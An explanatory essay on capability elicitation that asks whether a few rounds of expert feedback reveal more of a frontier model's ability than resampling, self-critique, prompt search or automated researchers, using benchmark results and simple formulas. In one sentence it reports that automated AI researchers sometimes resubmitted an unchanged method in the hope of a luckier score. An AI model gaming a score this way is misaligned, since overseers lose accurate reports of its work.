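# Expert Feedback in Capability Elicitation: Whether a Few Rounds of Human Guidance Reveal What a Frontier Model Can Do

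## Capability elicitation and the question of expert help

Capability elicitation is the work of bringing out an AI model's best performance after its training has ended. The models are mostly large language models, programs that produce text, computer code and commands, and whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, set during training. An evaluator can change the result considerably without changing the weights, by rewording the prompt, adding a calculator or a web browser, allowing twenty attempts instead of one, or telling the model what went wrong. Evaluators do much of this through the *scaffold*, which many researchers call a harness. It is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Light fine-tuning, a short stretch of extra training, also counts as elicitation, but it changes the weights, and the question here concerns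 a model whose weights stay fixed.

Capability test scores matter because people act on them. Some AI developers have made "if-then commitments" to take an agreed step, such as tightening security or pausing further training, if a model crosses a stated threshold of dangerous skill. A test that brings out only part of what the model can do will make the threshold look further away than it is. In its call for research proposals on capability evaluations, the funder Coefficient Giving therefore asked for tests that establish reliable upper bounds on performance "within available budgets".

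One way to raise a model's score is to have a human expert read its attempts, point out what is wrong with them and let it try again a few times. It is not yet known whether this reveals abilities that automated methods miss. There appears to be no study that combines live experts, only a few rounds of feedback, a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day), a strong automated method for comparison, and final tasks that the experts never saw. The available evidence covers parts of this setup, and some of it comes from experiments that use substitutes, such as an answer key in place of the expert.

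### What a score measures

A test score depends on both the model and its setup. Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, write $J_D(H; M)$ for the expected score of a model $M$ with harness $H$ on tasks from a distribution $D$. They hold $M$ fixed and vary $H$.

The same idea stretches to cover everything an evaluator might change. Let $e$ stand for a complete elicitation method: prompt, tools, scaffold, number of samples and rule for giving feedback. Let $E$ be the set of methods that the evaluator allows, $c(e)$ the cost of using method $e$, and $B$ the budget. Capability is then

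$$C_D(M; E, B) = \max_{e \in E,\; c(e) \le B} J_D(e; M)$$

or, in words, the best expected score that the fixed model can reach on that kind of task with the permitted methods at an affordable cost. A statement about "what the model can do" that leaves out $E$ and $B$ is incomplete.

The *elicitation gap* between a setup $e_0$ and a better setup $e_1$ is the difference in the model's scores, $J_D(e_1; M) - J_D(e_0; M)$. The largest possible gap for $e_0$ is $C_D(M; E, B) - J_D(e_0; M)$, the difference between its score and the best score achievable within the budget.

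Expert help enters as an enlargement of $E$. Write $X$ for the methods that include an expert, and the quantity in dispute is

$$\Delta = C_D(M; E \cup X, B) - C_D(M; E, B).$$

A larger set of options cannot have a lower maximum, so $\Delta$ is never negative. People can reasonably disagree about whether it is noticeably above zero once the automated methods in $E$ are good and the expert's fee comes out of the same $B$. An expert who beats a low-effort prompt has shown an elicitation gap, which is much easier to show than a positive $\Delta$.

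Nobody can try every method in $E$ to find the maximum, so the best measured score shows that capability is at least about that high, allowing for luck, but not how much higher it might be. Evaluators can approach the upper bound that Coefficient Giving asks for by searching harder, but failing to find a higher score never fully establishes that bound.

### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a current example of how large the gap can be. The benchmark consists of small turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules, and even the goal, by trying things. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced it, describes a score that measures efficiency rather than the share of games solved. For each level the model completes, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, divides a human baseline number of actions by the number the model took and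 squares the result. A model that needs 100 actions where the human baseline is 10 earns 1% for that level. Later levels count more than early ones, and unfinished levels earn nothing.

In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published results for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives headline scores of 62.7% on the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% on its Provider Adapter harness, both from the same day. The full results cover six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model works through a problem before it answers.

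| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (cost in US dollars) | Provider Adapter harness (cost in US dollars) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% (26,098) | 98.6% (17,332) | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% (37,317) | 98.4% (18,147) | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8% (40,705) | 99.9% (18,817) | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% (48,090) | 98.4% (19,285) | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% (38,166) | 98.0% (21,298) | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% (49,791) | 96.7% (23,457) | 61.5 |

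The headline gap of 37.2 points is between maximum effort on one harness and high effort on the other. At equal effort, the gap ranges from 35.9 to 80.5 points, so the Standard harness has no single elicitation gap.

We can apply the definition of capability to these figures if we treat each published score as the expected score. If $E$ contains all twelve combinations and the budget is 19,000 dollars, the capability is 99.9%. At 18,000 dollars, only the Provider Adapter at maximum effort is affordable, and the capability is 98.6%. If $E$ is restricted to the Standard harness, neither budget covers a single run, and the capability at 30,000 dollars is 62.7%. The better setup is also cheaper here, so a tight budget does not justify the lower score.

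This gap comes from software, not expert feedback; nobody coached Astra between games. The Standard harness sends the model a plain record of observations and the model's visible replies, and drops the oldest turns when the record grows too long. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, and it condenses old turns instead of deleting them. *When the Harness Decides Success* (Lencevicius, 2026) examines the causes of the corresponding gap for another model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, on four games. Summarising old turns instead of dropping them, while keeping the Standard harness's invitation to take notes, closed 86% of a 63-point gap without replaying earlier reasoning. Lencevicius counted one run per configuration and game, so the percentage is rough, but it suggests that a lack of memory caused most of what looked like low skill in that model.

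The right score to use depends on the evaluator's aim. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it puts all models behind the same minimal interface, and The Decoder reported that the foundation gave the same defence when OpenAI complained about an earlier model's low scores. That is a good reason to use it for ranking models, but 62.7% seriously underestimates the most that Astra can do. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including The Next Web's own, mixed the two kinds of score by comparing Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so the like-for-like comparison is with Astra's 62.7%.

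### What happens in an expert round

An *expert round* is one cycle in which a model attempts a task, an expert reads the attempt and gives guidance, and the model tries again. For example, a mathematician might read a model's proof of a theorem and find that the induction breaks at the second step. She can then tell the model about the broken step or change the setup, say by adding a tool that tests a claim on small cases. The model tries again, and she reads the new attempt. "A few rounds" means a handful of these cycles, not months of work alongside the model.

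Feedback can come from the model itself, a verifier or a human expert. In *self-critique*, the model judges and revises its own work without new information. This is inexpensive, and an evaluator has to measure how much it improves the model's answers before crediting an expert with any gains. A *verifier* is a program, test suite or proof checker that checks whether an answer is correct. It adds new information, but often very little. If it reports only that an answer is wrong, the model can rule out that answer but has to guess the reason. A human expert can explain where the error is, why it is an error and what sort of approach tends to work on such problems. The expert can also unintentionally give away part of the solution. This is called *answer leakage*, and it makes an improved score partly a measure of the expert's knowledge.

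ARC Prize staff released a deliberately extreme example of this kind, a "harness" that replays the moves of human players and, according to *ARC-AGI-3*, scores 100% on every public game. The foundation's "Human Intelligence Harness" entry scores 95.3% on its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. Neither score is evidence about a model. Real expert advice falls somewhere between replaying human moves and a bare "try again", and how much a score shows about the model depends largely on where the advice falls.

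*Instance guidance* is advice about the problem at hand, such as "your induction fails at the second step", and it helps only on that problem. *Transferable guidance* is a change to the prompt, tools, scaffold or examples that the evaluator then tests on problems the expert has not seen. The mathematician's small-case tool would count as transferable guidance once someone had tested it on theorems the mathematician had not seen.

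OpenAI's work on ARC-AGI-3 is close to a pure case of a person changing the setup. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how OpenAI staff read some of GPT-5.6 Sol's failed attempts and noticed that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action and, later, its older moves. Without giving the model hints about any game, they switched on two settings, one to retain reasoning and one to condense old turns, and the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI reports no held-out set (tasks that stay unseen until the final score), and it had an interest in the result. But the two memory settings contain nothing about any particular puzzle, so leakage is an unlikely explanation for the gain.

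Other changes transfer less well. ARC Prize hired researchers to build general harnesses with three public games in view, then ran those harnesses on the whole public set. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87 but stayed at 0.0% on the game BP35. The foundation concludes in *ARC-AGI-3* that gains from such engineering do not carry over to unseen games. That seems a little too strong, since TR87 was not one of the three games. It would be fairer to say that the gains carry over partially and unpredictably.

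Lehmann and Vahdati measure this shortfall with the *harness adaptation gap*, which is the improvement on the tasks that supplied the feedback minus the improvement on held-out tasks. In their experiment, models revised their own harnesses twice after playing five development games, with no human involved. Across 27 independent runs, the mean score rose by 8.42 points on the development games and by 2.80 points on twenty held-out games (95% interval −1.44 to 7.35), so the adaptation gap was 5.62 points. The same measure could also be applied to an expert's changes. They also note that harnesses built under human steering reach 100 on the public games. This shows how much room for improvement there was, but it does not show that human steering transfers better, because anyone who designs a harness can see those games.

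### Three strengths of the claim

"Expert feedback reveals what a model can do" may mean any of three things, and they need different evidence.

The weakest version of the claim is that a few rounds of expert guidance improve the model's answer to the problem at hand. A before-and-after comparison supports this, provided the model would not have improved as much by trying again on its own. Guidance specific to that problem is enough, and for someone who only needs the problem solved, it hardly matters if the expert gives away part of the answer.

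A stronger reading is that the expert's guidance leads to lasting improvement on unseen problems of the same kind. To test this, the evaluator has to freeze the setup after the expert's changes, remove the expert, and compare the model's score on held-out problems with that of the best automated method of similar cost.

On the strongest reading, rounds of expert feedback let the model succeed at a kind of task people thought it couldn't do. Such a success would be an *undiscovered capability*, meaning a performance that the model can reach under reasonable elicitation but that no earlier evaluation has recorded. The earlier failures need as much scrutiny as the new success, because a task that seems out of reach is often out of reach only in the setups people have tried. Astra scored 17.5% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness at low effort, and someone who knew only that result might have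 concluded that it couldn't do most of the benchmark. A change in memory handling, without expert help, raised the score to 98.0%.

All three readings concern elicitation, where a person helps the model and the evaluator wants to learn about the model. In studies of *human uplift*, the model helps a person, such as a novice following a laboratory protocol, and researchers measure how much better the person does than without it. Coefficient Giving treats uplift studies as a separate line of work, and lists among its open questions how to measure the human effort that goes into prompts and scaffolds. A long chat in which a chemist and a model solve a problem together could serve either purpose, but alone it shows only that the pair succeeded. An elicitation study would compare that result with what the model does without the chemist, while an uplift study would compare it with what the chemist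 does without the model.

### What published evaluations disclose

All of this assumes that evaluators report their setups, but most do not, at least in academic work on applied tasks. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, searched a large index of scholarly papers for work on language models published between January 2022 and April 2026. They found 112,303 candidates, of which 18,574 evaluated a named model on a task in medicine, law, coding, education, science or a neighbouring field, and they could read the full text of 4,766.

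Of the 3,052 full texts for which the applicable settings could be determined, 36 (1.18%) disclosed all of them. The rate rose from 0.60% for papers from 2023 to 3.00% for those from 2026. Most papers described their prompting strategy (71.9%), but only 5.6% of the papers on models able to use tools disclosed whether the model had any. For models with an optional reasoning mode, 21.2% of full texts and 2.2% of abstracts disclosed whether it was on. Only 18.4% gave the date of the evaluation.

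The models were also often old. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, the median paper's best model scored 10.45 points below the best one available at the time, a shortfall roughly 30% larger than the one that separates Claude 3.7 Sonnet from the newer Claude Opus 4.5. That figure relies on guessed evaluation dates. The median was much smaller, at 3.52 points, in the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with an index score. Still, an estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" or language models in general.

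A language model did most of the coding of these papers, and humans checked a sample. Gringras and Salahshoor re-ran none of the evaluations, so their audit does not show how many of the published scores would change in a better setup. They extracted eight configuration fields: access method, temperature (a setting for randomness), prompting strategy, reasoning mode, thinking effort, tool use, scaffolding and the use of several agents. None of these fields records whether a person guided the model between attempts.

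## Setting the baseline: what a model reaches without a human

Suppose an expert comments on a model's failed proof, and the next attempt succeeds. The comment may have helped, but the model also got another try, more computing time and a look at its earlier work, all of which an evaluator can provide without an expert. Expert rounds are worth their cost only if they beat the best result that automatic methods reach on the same tasks. That best result is the term $C_D(M; E, B)$ in the definition of $\Delta$.

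The automatic methods range from asking the same question again to running a team of AI agents for two days. Some are easy to beat, so a report that expert feedback raised a score means little until the reader knows what it was up against. (Matching the two budgets is a separate problem, which belongs with the design of the test.)

### Asking again

The cheapest alternative is to let the model try several times. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each solves a given problem with probability $q$, then

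$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - q)^k.$$

A model that solves a problem one time in ten has a 41% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts. So if an expert reads a failed attempt and then guides five more, the baseline to beat is 41%, not 10%.

Putting a benchmark average into this formula would be a mistake, because an average of 10% could mean that the model solves every problem one time in ten, or that it always solves a tenth of them and never solves the rest. In the second case more attempts add nothing, so an expert who helps the model solve one of the remaining problems has achieved a result that resampling could not.

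Pass@k also assumes that someone can recognise the successful attempt. A verifier makes this trivial for code with good tests or proofs in a formal language. For an essay or a research plan, a model working without a human has to choose among its own attempts, and it may choose badly. If an expert chooses which attempt to submit, the evaluator should count that help separately from any advice the expert gives.

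### When criticism pays

Criticism can also do harm, because a reviewer who doubts a right answer may cause the model to abandon it. Let $p$ be the share of answers that are right at first. A reviewer, either the model or an expert, then checks every answer, and the model revises those that the reviewer rejects. Write $d$ for the chance that the reviewer spots a wrong answer and $r$ for the chance that the revision then repairs it. Write $f$ for the chance of a false alarm over a right answer and $b$ for the chance that the revision then spoils it. The net change in accuracy from one round is

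$$g = (1-p)\,d\,r - p\,f\,b.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model starts with $p = 0.7$ and criticises its own work with $d = 0.3$, $r = 0.4$, $f = 0.1$ and $b = 0.5$. Repairs add $0.3 \times 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.036$ and false alarms subtract $0.7 \times 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.035$, so the round gains about 0.1 percentage points. If an expert reviews the work instead, with $d = 0.9$ and $f = 0.02$, and the model's revising skills stay the same, repairs add 0.108, false alarms subtract 0.007, and the round gains about 10 points. Better detection accounts for 7.2 points of the difference, and fewer false alarms account for the other 2.8.

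The example keeps $r$ at 0.4 for both reviewers, which is probably unfair to the expert, since a good explanation of an error makes it easier to repair. Answer leakage also raises $r$. If the expert states the right answer whenever the model is wrong, $r$ goes to 1 and the gain rises to 26.3 points, but most of the extra gain reflects what the expert knows.

The effect of self-critique also depends on the model's starting accuracy. With the same invented rates, self-critique would gain 6.9 points for a model that starts at 30% and lose 3.3 points for one that starts at 90%, because the more accurate model has fewer errors to fix and more right answers to spoil. As a model's first attempts improve, its judgement has to improve too, or self-critique will start to lower its accuracy.

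Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, describe repeated revision in nearly the same way, as a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on the present one. In their notation, $p_{cw} = dr$ is the chance that a wrong answer becomes right, and $p_{cc} = 1 - fb$ is the chance that a right answer stays right. If these rates hold from round to round, accuracy tends towards

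$$p^* = \frac{dr}{dr + fb}.$$

In the invented example, the model that criticises itself can't exceed 70.6%, no matter how many rounds it has. With the expert's feedback, the limit is 97.3%, and the model reaches 90.5% after three rounds.

### Self-critique in practice

Self-critique became popular in 2023 with Self-Refine, a method by Madaan and colleagues in which a model writes an answer, criticises it and revises it. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of feedback given in words, credits Self-Refine with substantial gains on a range of generation tasks. Also in 2023, Huang and colleagues found that language models often struggled to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying to could lower their accuracy. Both findings can be true because the tasks differ. A dull paragraph usually has visible faults and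 no single right version that revision could spoil, whereas a model that misunderstood a maths problem the first time may well misunderstand it again when it checks.

Xie and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model for writing code, on CodeContests, a set of difficult competitive programming problems with automatic tests. They recorded how many programs changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong. All figures in the table are percentages of all problems.

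| Feedback before the revision | Final accuracy | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first attempt) | 7.88 | – | – |
| Self-critique | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 |
| Raw test results | 8.97 | 2.42 | 1.33 |
| Self-critique with test results | 11.76 | 3.88 | 0.00 |
| Trained critic, no test results | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |
| Trained critic, five rounds | 16.24 | 9.21 | 0.85 |

Self-critique alone gained about half a point. Dividing the last two columns by the number of answers that could have changed shows why. The model repaired 2.5% of its wrong programs (2.30 out of 92.12) and spoiled 23% of its right ones (1.82 out of 7.88). At those rates, the formula for $p^*$ gives a ceiling of 9.8% and a forecast of 9.3% after five rounds. Xie and colleagues measured 9.21%.

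On MBPP+, a set of easier programming problems, the same model started at 77.83%. One round of self-critique fixed 3.49% of the programs and broke another 3.49%, and after five rounds accuracy had fallen to 76.03%. GPT-4o, a stronger model, did no better as its own critic on CodeContests. Its score rose from 20.61% to 20.97% after one round and was back at 20.61% after five.

*RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on five mathematics benchmarks and three sets of multiple-choice questions. Each model solved the problems step by step, then criticised and corrected its own solutions. Average accuracy fell by 1.8 to 5.1 points for five models and rose by 3.3 points for o1-mini, the only one built for extended reasoning. The largest single drop was 35.6 points, by a version of Qwen2.5 specialised in mathematics on MMLU-STEM, a set of science and mathematics questions. Most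 models corrected fewer than 5% of answers and often changed more than 10% from right to wrong.

The o1-mini result may not be the start of a trend in which reasoning models can do what older ones could not. o1-mini's first answers scored 68.1% on ARC, a set of school science questions, where every other model scored at least 86.7%, and 20.1% on College Math, where the others all scored above 40%. After self-critique it scored 87.5% and 44.1%, about where the others had started. These gains seem to come at least partly from fixing badly formatted or unfinished answers, although Tang and colleagues interpret them as a strength in self-reflection. After self-critique, o1-mini also lost 23.1 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 28.0 on MMLU-STEM.

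These models are old by the standards of GPT-6 Astra, and the evidence on self-critique may well be out of date. A current reasoning model already checks its work while it thinks, so its first answer includes some self-critique. An extra round could add less than before, or it could draw on much better judgement. RefineBench is also relevant because it compares self-directed with guided revision. An evaluator who wants to know $d$ and $f$ for a current model has to measure them on that model and that kind of task, which only requires counting the answers that changed in each direction.

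The older work contains one hint that an expert might help just by pointing out where the errors are. Tang and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Tyen and colleagues, which found that language models struggled to find reasoning errors but could correct them once someone had marked the location. In terms of the formula, $d$ was low and $r$ was respectable, as in the invented example.

### Criticism with outside information

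According to Tayal and colleagues, self-critique is weak because it is circular. The critic shares the writer's blind spots, and if an error comes from missing knowledge, reflection can't supply that knowledge. Debate between several copies of a model has the same problem when the copies share biases, and the survey reports that current debate methods don't consistently beat simpler single-agent ones.

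For code, test results give the model new information about whether its program works. In the experiment by Xie and colleagues, the raw test output raised the score by about one point, while a critique that the model wrote after reading the output raised it by nearly four. The model needed both the new information and a chance to interpret it. Critiques written with test results also never led the model to break a correct program, presumably because a correct program passes its tests and leaves nothing to criticize.

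An evaluator can get a similar improvement without tests at the time of use by training a separate critic. Xie and colleagues first had a model write critiques with hints from test results, then trained the critic to produce such critiques without the hints. They trained it further with reinforcement learning, automatically rewarding a critique if the model under test, whose weights stayed fixed, read it and then wrote a program that passed the tests. One round of critique raised the model's accuracy from 7.88% to 11.76%, and five rounds raised it to 16.24%. Five rounds also raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 20.61% to 25.45%, although GPT-4o was not used to train the critic.

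The gains shrank quickly. Three successive rounds added 3.88, 2.42 and 0.97 points, and two more added 1.09 together. If the repair rate from the first round had held, five rounds would have reached about 22%. The gains probably shrank because the easy errors were fixed first and the remaining ones were harder to see or fix. Gains from a human expert's feedback should also shrink, so the first expert round is a poor basis for forecasting the result of five.

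How much the content of the criticism matters is clearest in an experiment by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*. They took a small model with seven billion weights, trained it on reasoning problems until it stopped improving, and collected the 29% of training questions on which it still failed all four of its attempts. The model then revised its failed answers after one of three messages:

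- The message that the solution was wrong led to a correct revision on 7.05% of the questions.
- The same message with the correct final answer added led to one on 6.88%.
- A step-by-step critique, written by a model, led to one on 55.37%.

Some of the 7% would presumably have come from fresh attempts without any message, since a model that fails four times can still succeed on the fifth. Surprisingly, the final answer did not help. This small model seems to have been unable to work backwards from a number to a valid solution, though a frontier model might manage it. The step-by-step critique gave the model something to follow, and perhaps gave away a good deal, because a critique that correctly recalculates step seven supplies part of the solution. But no human took part, so an expert who helped this model on half of those questions would only have matched an automatic critic.

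Zhang and colleagues offer an idealised argument for the size of the effect. Suppose a solution has $L$ steps with $S$ options at each. A solver told only that its answer is wrong may have to search about $S^L$ combinations. If the critic points to the first wrong step each time, the solver can settle the steps one by one in at most $SL$ tries. If the critic also supplies the correction, it takes about $L$ tries. With ten steps and five options, those figures are 9.8 million, 50 and 10. Nearly all of the saving comes from learning where the error is, so in this setting an expert could give most of the useful help without stating any correct step.

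Their paper goes on to use such critiques in training, with large gains, but that changes the model's weights.

### Searching for a better prompt

All of the methods so far work on one answer at a time. An evaluator can also automate an expert's changes to the setup by having a program search for a better prompt and keep what works. A leading example is GEPA (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025). It needs a set of practice tasks and a way to score them, and its budget is counted in *rollouts*. One rollout is one run of the system on one task, including the scoring. GEPA runs in a loop, as follows.

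1. GEPA splits the practice tasks into a feedback set and a selection set, puts the starting prompt into a pool, and scores it on every selection task.
2. It picks a prompt from the pool. To do so, it finds the best score on each selection task, keeps the prompts that hold at least one of these best scores, and removes any that another prompt beats overall. It then draws one at random, with more chance for prompts that lead on more tasks.
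3. It runs the system with that prompt on a small batch of feedback tasks and records the model's reasoning, its tool calls, the score, and any text from the scoring program, such as a compiler's error message.
4. A language model reads this record, works out what in the prompt caused the failures, and writes a revised prompt.
5. GEPA runs the revised prompt on the same batch. If the average score has risen, the prompt joins the pool and GEPA scores it on the whole selection set. Otherwise GEPA throws it away.
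6. The loop repeats from the second step until the budget runs out, and GEPA returns the prompt with the best average on the selection set.

If the system has several prompts for different stages of the work, GEPA revises them in turn.

The random draw in the second step lets GEPA keep developing unusual ideas. If prompt A leads on three tasks and prompt B on one, GEPA revises B a quarter of the time, even when B has a poor average, because B evidently contains something useful that A lacks. On four tasks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model, this rule gained 12.44 points over the starting prompts, compared with 6.05 for always revising the best prompt. The latter method tended to find one good idea and use the rest of its budget refining it.

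Agrawal and colleagues tested the final prompts on unseen questions from six benchmarks. Average accuracy rose from 53.03% to 65.22% for GPT-4.1 Mini and from 45.23% to 54.85% for Qwen3 8B. GPT-4.1 Mini improved by 31 points on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, but by only about 5 on IFBench, a test of following instructions. For Qwen3 8B, reinforcement learning gained 3.68 points on average with 24,000 rollouts per benchmark, while GEPA gained 9.62 with about 3,900. Prompts that GEPA had developed on Qwen3 8B also raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9 points without further changes. Much of what the search found was therefore specific to the tasks rather than to one model.

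This is a hard baseline for an expert who offers transferable guidance to beat. Like her, GEPA diagnoses failures and rewrites instructions, but it can do so hundreds of times. It needs scored practice tasks, which an evaluator may not have in a new field. Agrawal and colleagues note that GEPA can also use explanations written by human graders as feedback, so an evaluator could measure what an expert's comments add by running it with and without them.

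The choice of automatic method can decide whether an expert appears to help. In an early experiment on writing code for a specialised AMD processor, GPT-4o reached 4.25% of the hardware's vector capacity on average after up to ten revisions with compiler errors and performance data. When it could also look things up in technical manuals, it reached 16.33%. With GEPA, an automatic search method, it reached 30.52% without the manuals. If an engineer's advice had got GPT-4o to 20%, that would have been almost five times the result from plain revisions but still below the result from GEPA.

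A poor prompt, by contrast, can make almost any help look highly effective. Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to search for harmless-looking instructions that would lower the score. One prompt, padded with irrelevant trivia, cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on a mathematics competition from 76% to 10%. In most cases, the model had taken a formatting rule literally and ended its response with a placeholder instead of an answer. Anyone who read a few transcripts would have spotted this, and fixing it would have looked like revealing 66 points of mathematical ability.

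### Larger budgets

An evaluator can also use more compute on each problem. In the ARC-AGI-3 results for GPT-6 Astra on the Standard harness, raising reasoning effort from low to maximum increased the score by 45 points, although the model scored lower with low effort than with none.

*Frontier-Eng* (Chi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful evidence on long runs of trial and revision. The benchmark has 47 engineering tasks, each with a working design that a model tries to improve. In one, the model adjusts a charging schedule so that a battery charges faster without overheating or wearing out. A simulator that the model can't alter scores every version.

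Chi and colleagues ran an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, for 500 iterations on each task. The frequency of new best scores fell roughly as $1/t$, where $t$ is the iteration number, and the $k$-th improvement on a task was about $1/k$ as large as the first. The median number of improvements per task was seven. These trends imply that about 59% of all improvements occur within the first 30 iterations, and that the seventh improvement contributes only 5 or 6% of the total gain. Chi and colleagues conclude that further iterations add almost nothing after about 50 to 100.

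That holds for the average iteration, but later iterations can still bring gains. In separate runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and the same search program, the median task had achieved 97% of its total gain after a quarter of the run, but its last improvement came 70% of the way through.

They also tested ways to divide a fixed budget of 256 iterations on ten of the tasks. One chain of 256 did best. Two or four shorter chains came within 1% of it, and sixteen chains of sixteen reached 91%. So where a verifier gives useful feedback at each step, resampling from scratch is a weaker use of the budget than continuing a chain, although running a few chains in parallel lowers performance only slightly.

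For expert rounds, these curves mainly show that timing matters when judging whether feedback raised the score. If an engineer comments at iteration 10 and the score rises at iteration 12, it would probably have risen soon anyway. A rise just after a comment at iteration 150, following a long plateau, would be far better evidence that the comment helped. The Frontier-Eng experiments included no such comments, so they don't show whether human feedback restarts a stalled search.

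### Automated researchers against human ideas

The most serious challenge to the value of expert guidance comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic and its fellows programme. They built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and had them look for training methods that would correct bad behaviour, such as deception or flattery, in smaller models. Only the smaller models' weights changed, so the study also measures how well Claude Opus 4.8, with its weights fixed, does research in a good scaffold.

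Five automated researchers worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each read a shared literature survey and the others' results, proposed a method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes, received the model's benchmark scores and started again. For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year of experience in AI safety and a published paper on one of the problems. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea.

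The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven problems for which people had submitted ideas, and overtook it after 6.4 hours on average. An automated researcher cost about $4 an hour in model fees, so running five for 6.4 hours cost about $128, excluding the hardware for training. A human researcher cost $150 an hour, or up to $1,200 for one person's eight hours.

The comparison favours the automated researchers in two ways, both of which Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans submitted one idea without seeing any results, whereas the automated researchers could revise theirs repeatedly. The automated figure is also inflated because it is the best of about 150 scored methods, and the top score among many noisy measurements is usually partly luck. In 26 of the 1,601 runs, the automated researchers even resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. The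 best methods also beat the untrained models on a hidden benchmark, so luck can't explain all of their success, but it could explain part of their lead over the humans.

A second experiment tested expert guidance more directly. Chen and colleagues started each of 30 new runs from a human idea, with instructions to try it faithfully first and then improve or abandon it. They compared these with 30 runs in which the automated researchers chose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. Since both groups had read the same literature survey, this shows only that a specialist's choice of starting point added nothing noticeable to what the model could find by reading, not that human ideas are useless.

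Neither experiment includes a round of expert feedback. The specialists gave their advice before the first attempt and never saw a failure. Their knowledge might have helped more at hour 20, with a plateau on the leaderboard and a dozen failed methods to read. Still, the result shows how high the baseline can be when a strong model has a good scaffold, two days and a reliable score to optimize.

The reliable score may be the most important of these. Chen and colleagues limit their claim to failures that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of alignment research consists of vaguely defined tasks whose results are hard to check, and that both automated researchers and the humans who supervise them will miss systematic errors in such work. An automatic search has no reliable score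 to optimize on these tasks, so the baseline is likely to be weaker and an expert has more room to help. But the expert's own $d$ and $f$ are also in doubt, and without a trustworthy score it is hard to tell whether her guidance improved the work or only made it more convincing to her.

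## Choosing what the expert says: evidence from feedback experiments

An expert who has read a failed attempt has to decide how much to say about it. Too little feedback may not help the model do better than it would alone, while too much gives away part of the answer. Researchers have run many experiments on different kinds of feedback, most of which used an answer key or another model instead of an expert.

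### A ladder of help

Suppose a model has to find how many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by 6 or by 10. It counts 166 multiples of 6 and 100 multiples of 10, then subtracts the numbers it has counted twice. It takes these to be the multiples of 60, finds 16 of them and answers 250. The right answer is 233, because the numbers divisible by both 6 and 10 are the multiples of 30, and there are 33 of those. The table lists several responses an expert could give, from least to most informative.

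| Kind of help | What the expert says | What the model still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Try again | "Please have another go." | Decide whether anything is wrong, then find and fix it |
| Verdict | "250 is wrong." | Find the error and fix it |
| Location | "The mistake is in the numbers you counted twice." | Work out what is wrong with that count |
| Explanation | "90 is divisible by both 6 and 10 but isn't a multiple of 60." | Find the right rule for the overlap |
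| Method | "Count the multiples of the least common multiple of 6 and 10." | Work out that this is 30, count and subtract |
| Part of the answer | "33 numbers are divisible by both." | Subtract 33 from 266 |

"Try again" is the least informative feedback only if the expert also says it after right answers. If she says it only after wrong ones, the model can infer that its answer was wrong. The wording of an explanation matters too. If she had used 30 as her example instead of 90, she would have revealed the number on which the whole solution depends. Bits of help, a measure based on how many alternatives a comment rules out, can quantify these differences.

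### What each kind of help is worth

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) compared several of these kinds of help on answers with planted errors. The study started with answers by o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, to 500 hard questions on subjects such as code, mathematics and logic. Gemini 3 Flash then spoiled each answer in four ways, for example by swapping cause and effect or deleting the condition that stops a database command from erasing every account. Two models revised the spoiled answers, and a stronger model checked whether the planted error was gone.

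| Feedback before the revision | Errors fixed by Gemini 3 Flash | Errors fixed by Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None, only a request to improve the answer | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| There is a problem | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

A bare verdict removed about 25% of the errors that Gemini missed without feedback, naming the problem removed 47%, and giving the fix removed 68%. For the much smaller Qwen model, the shares were 20%, 33% and 62%. The two middle rows come from a smaller sample, so these percentages are approximate. Planted errors are probably easier to fix than real ones, because they are small faults that Gemini 3 Flash deliberately edited into otherwise good answers, not the result of a misunderstanding.

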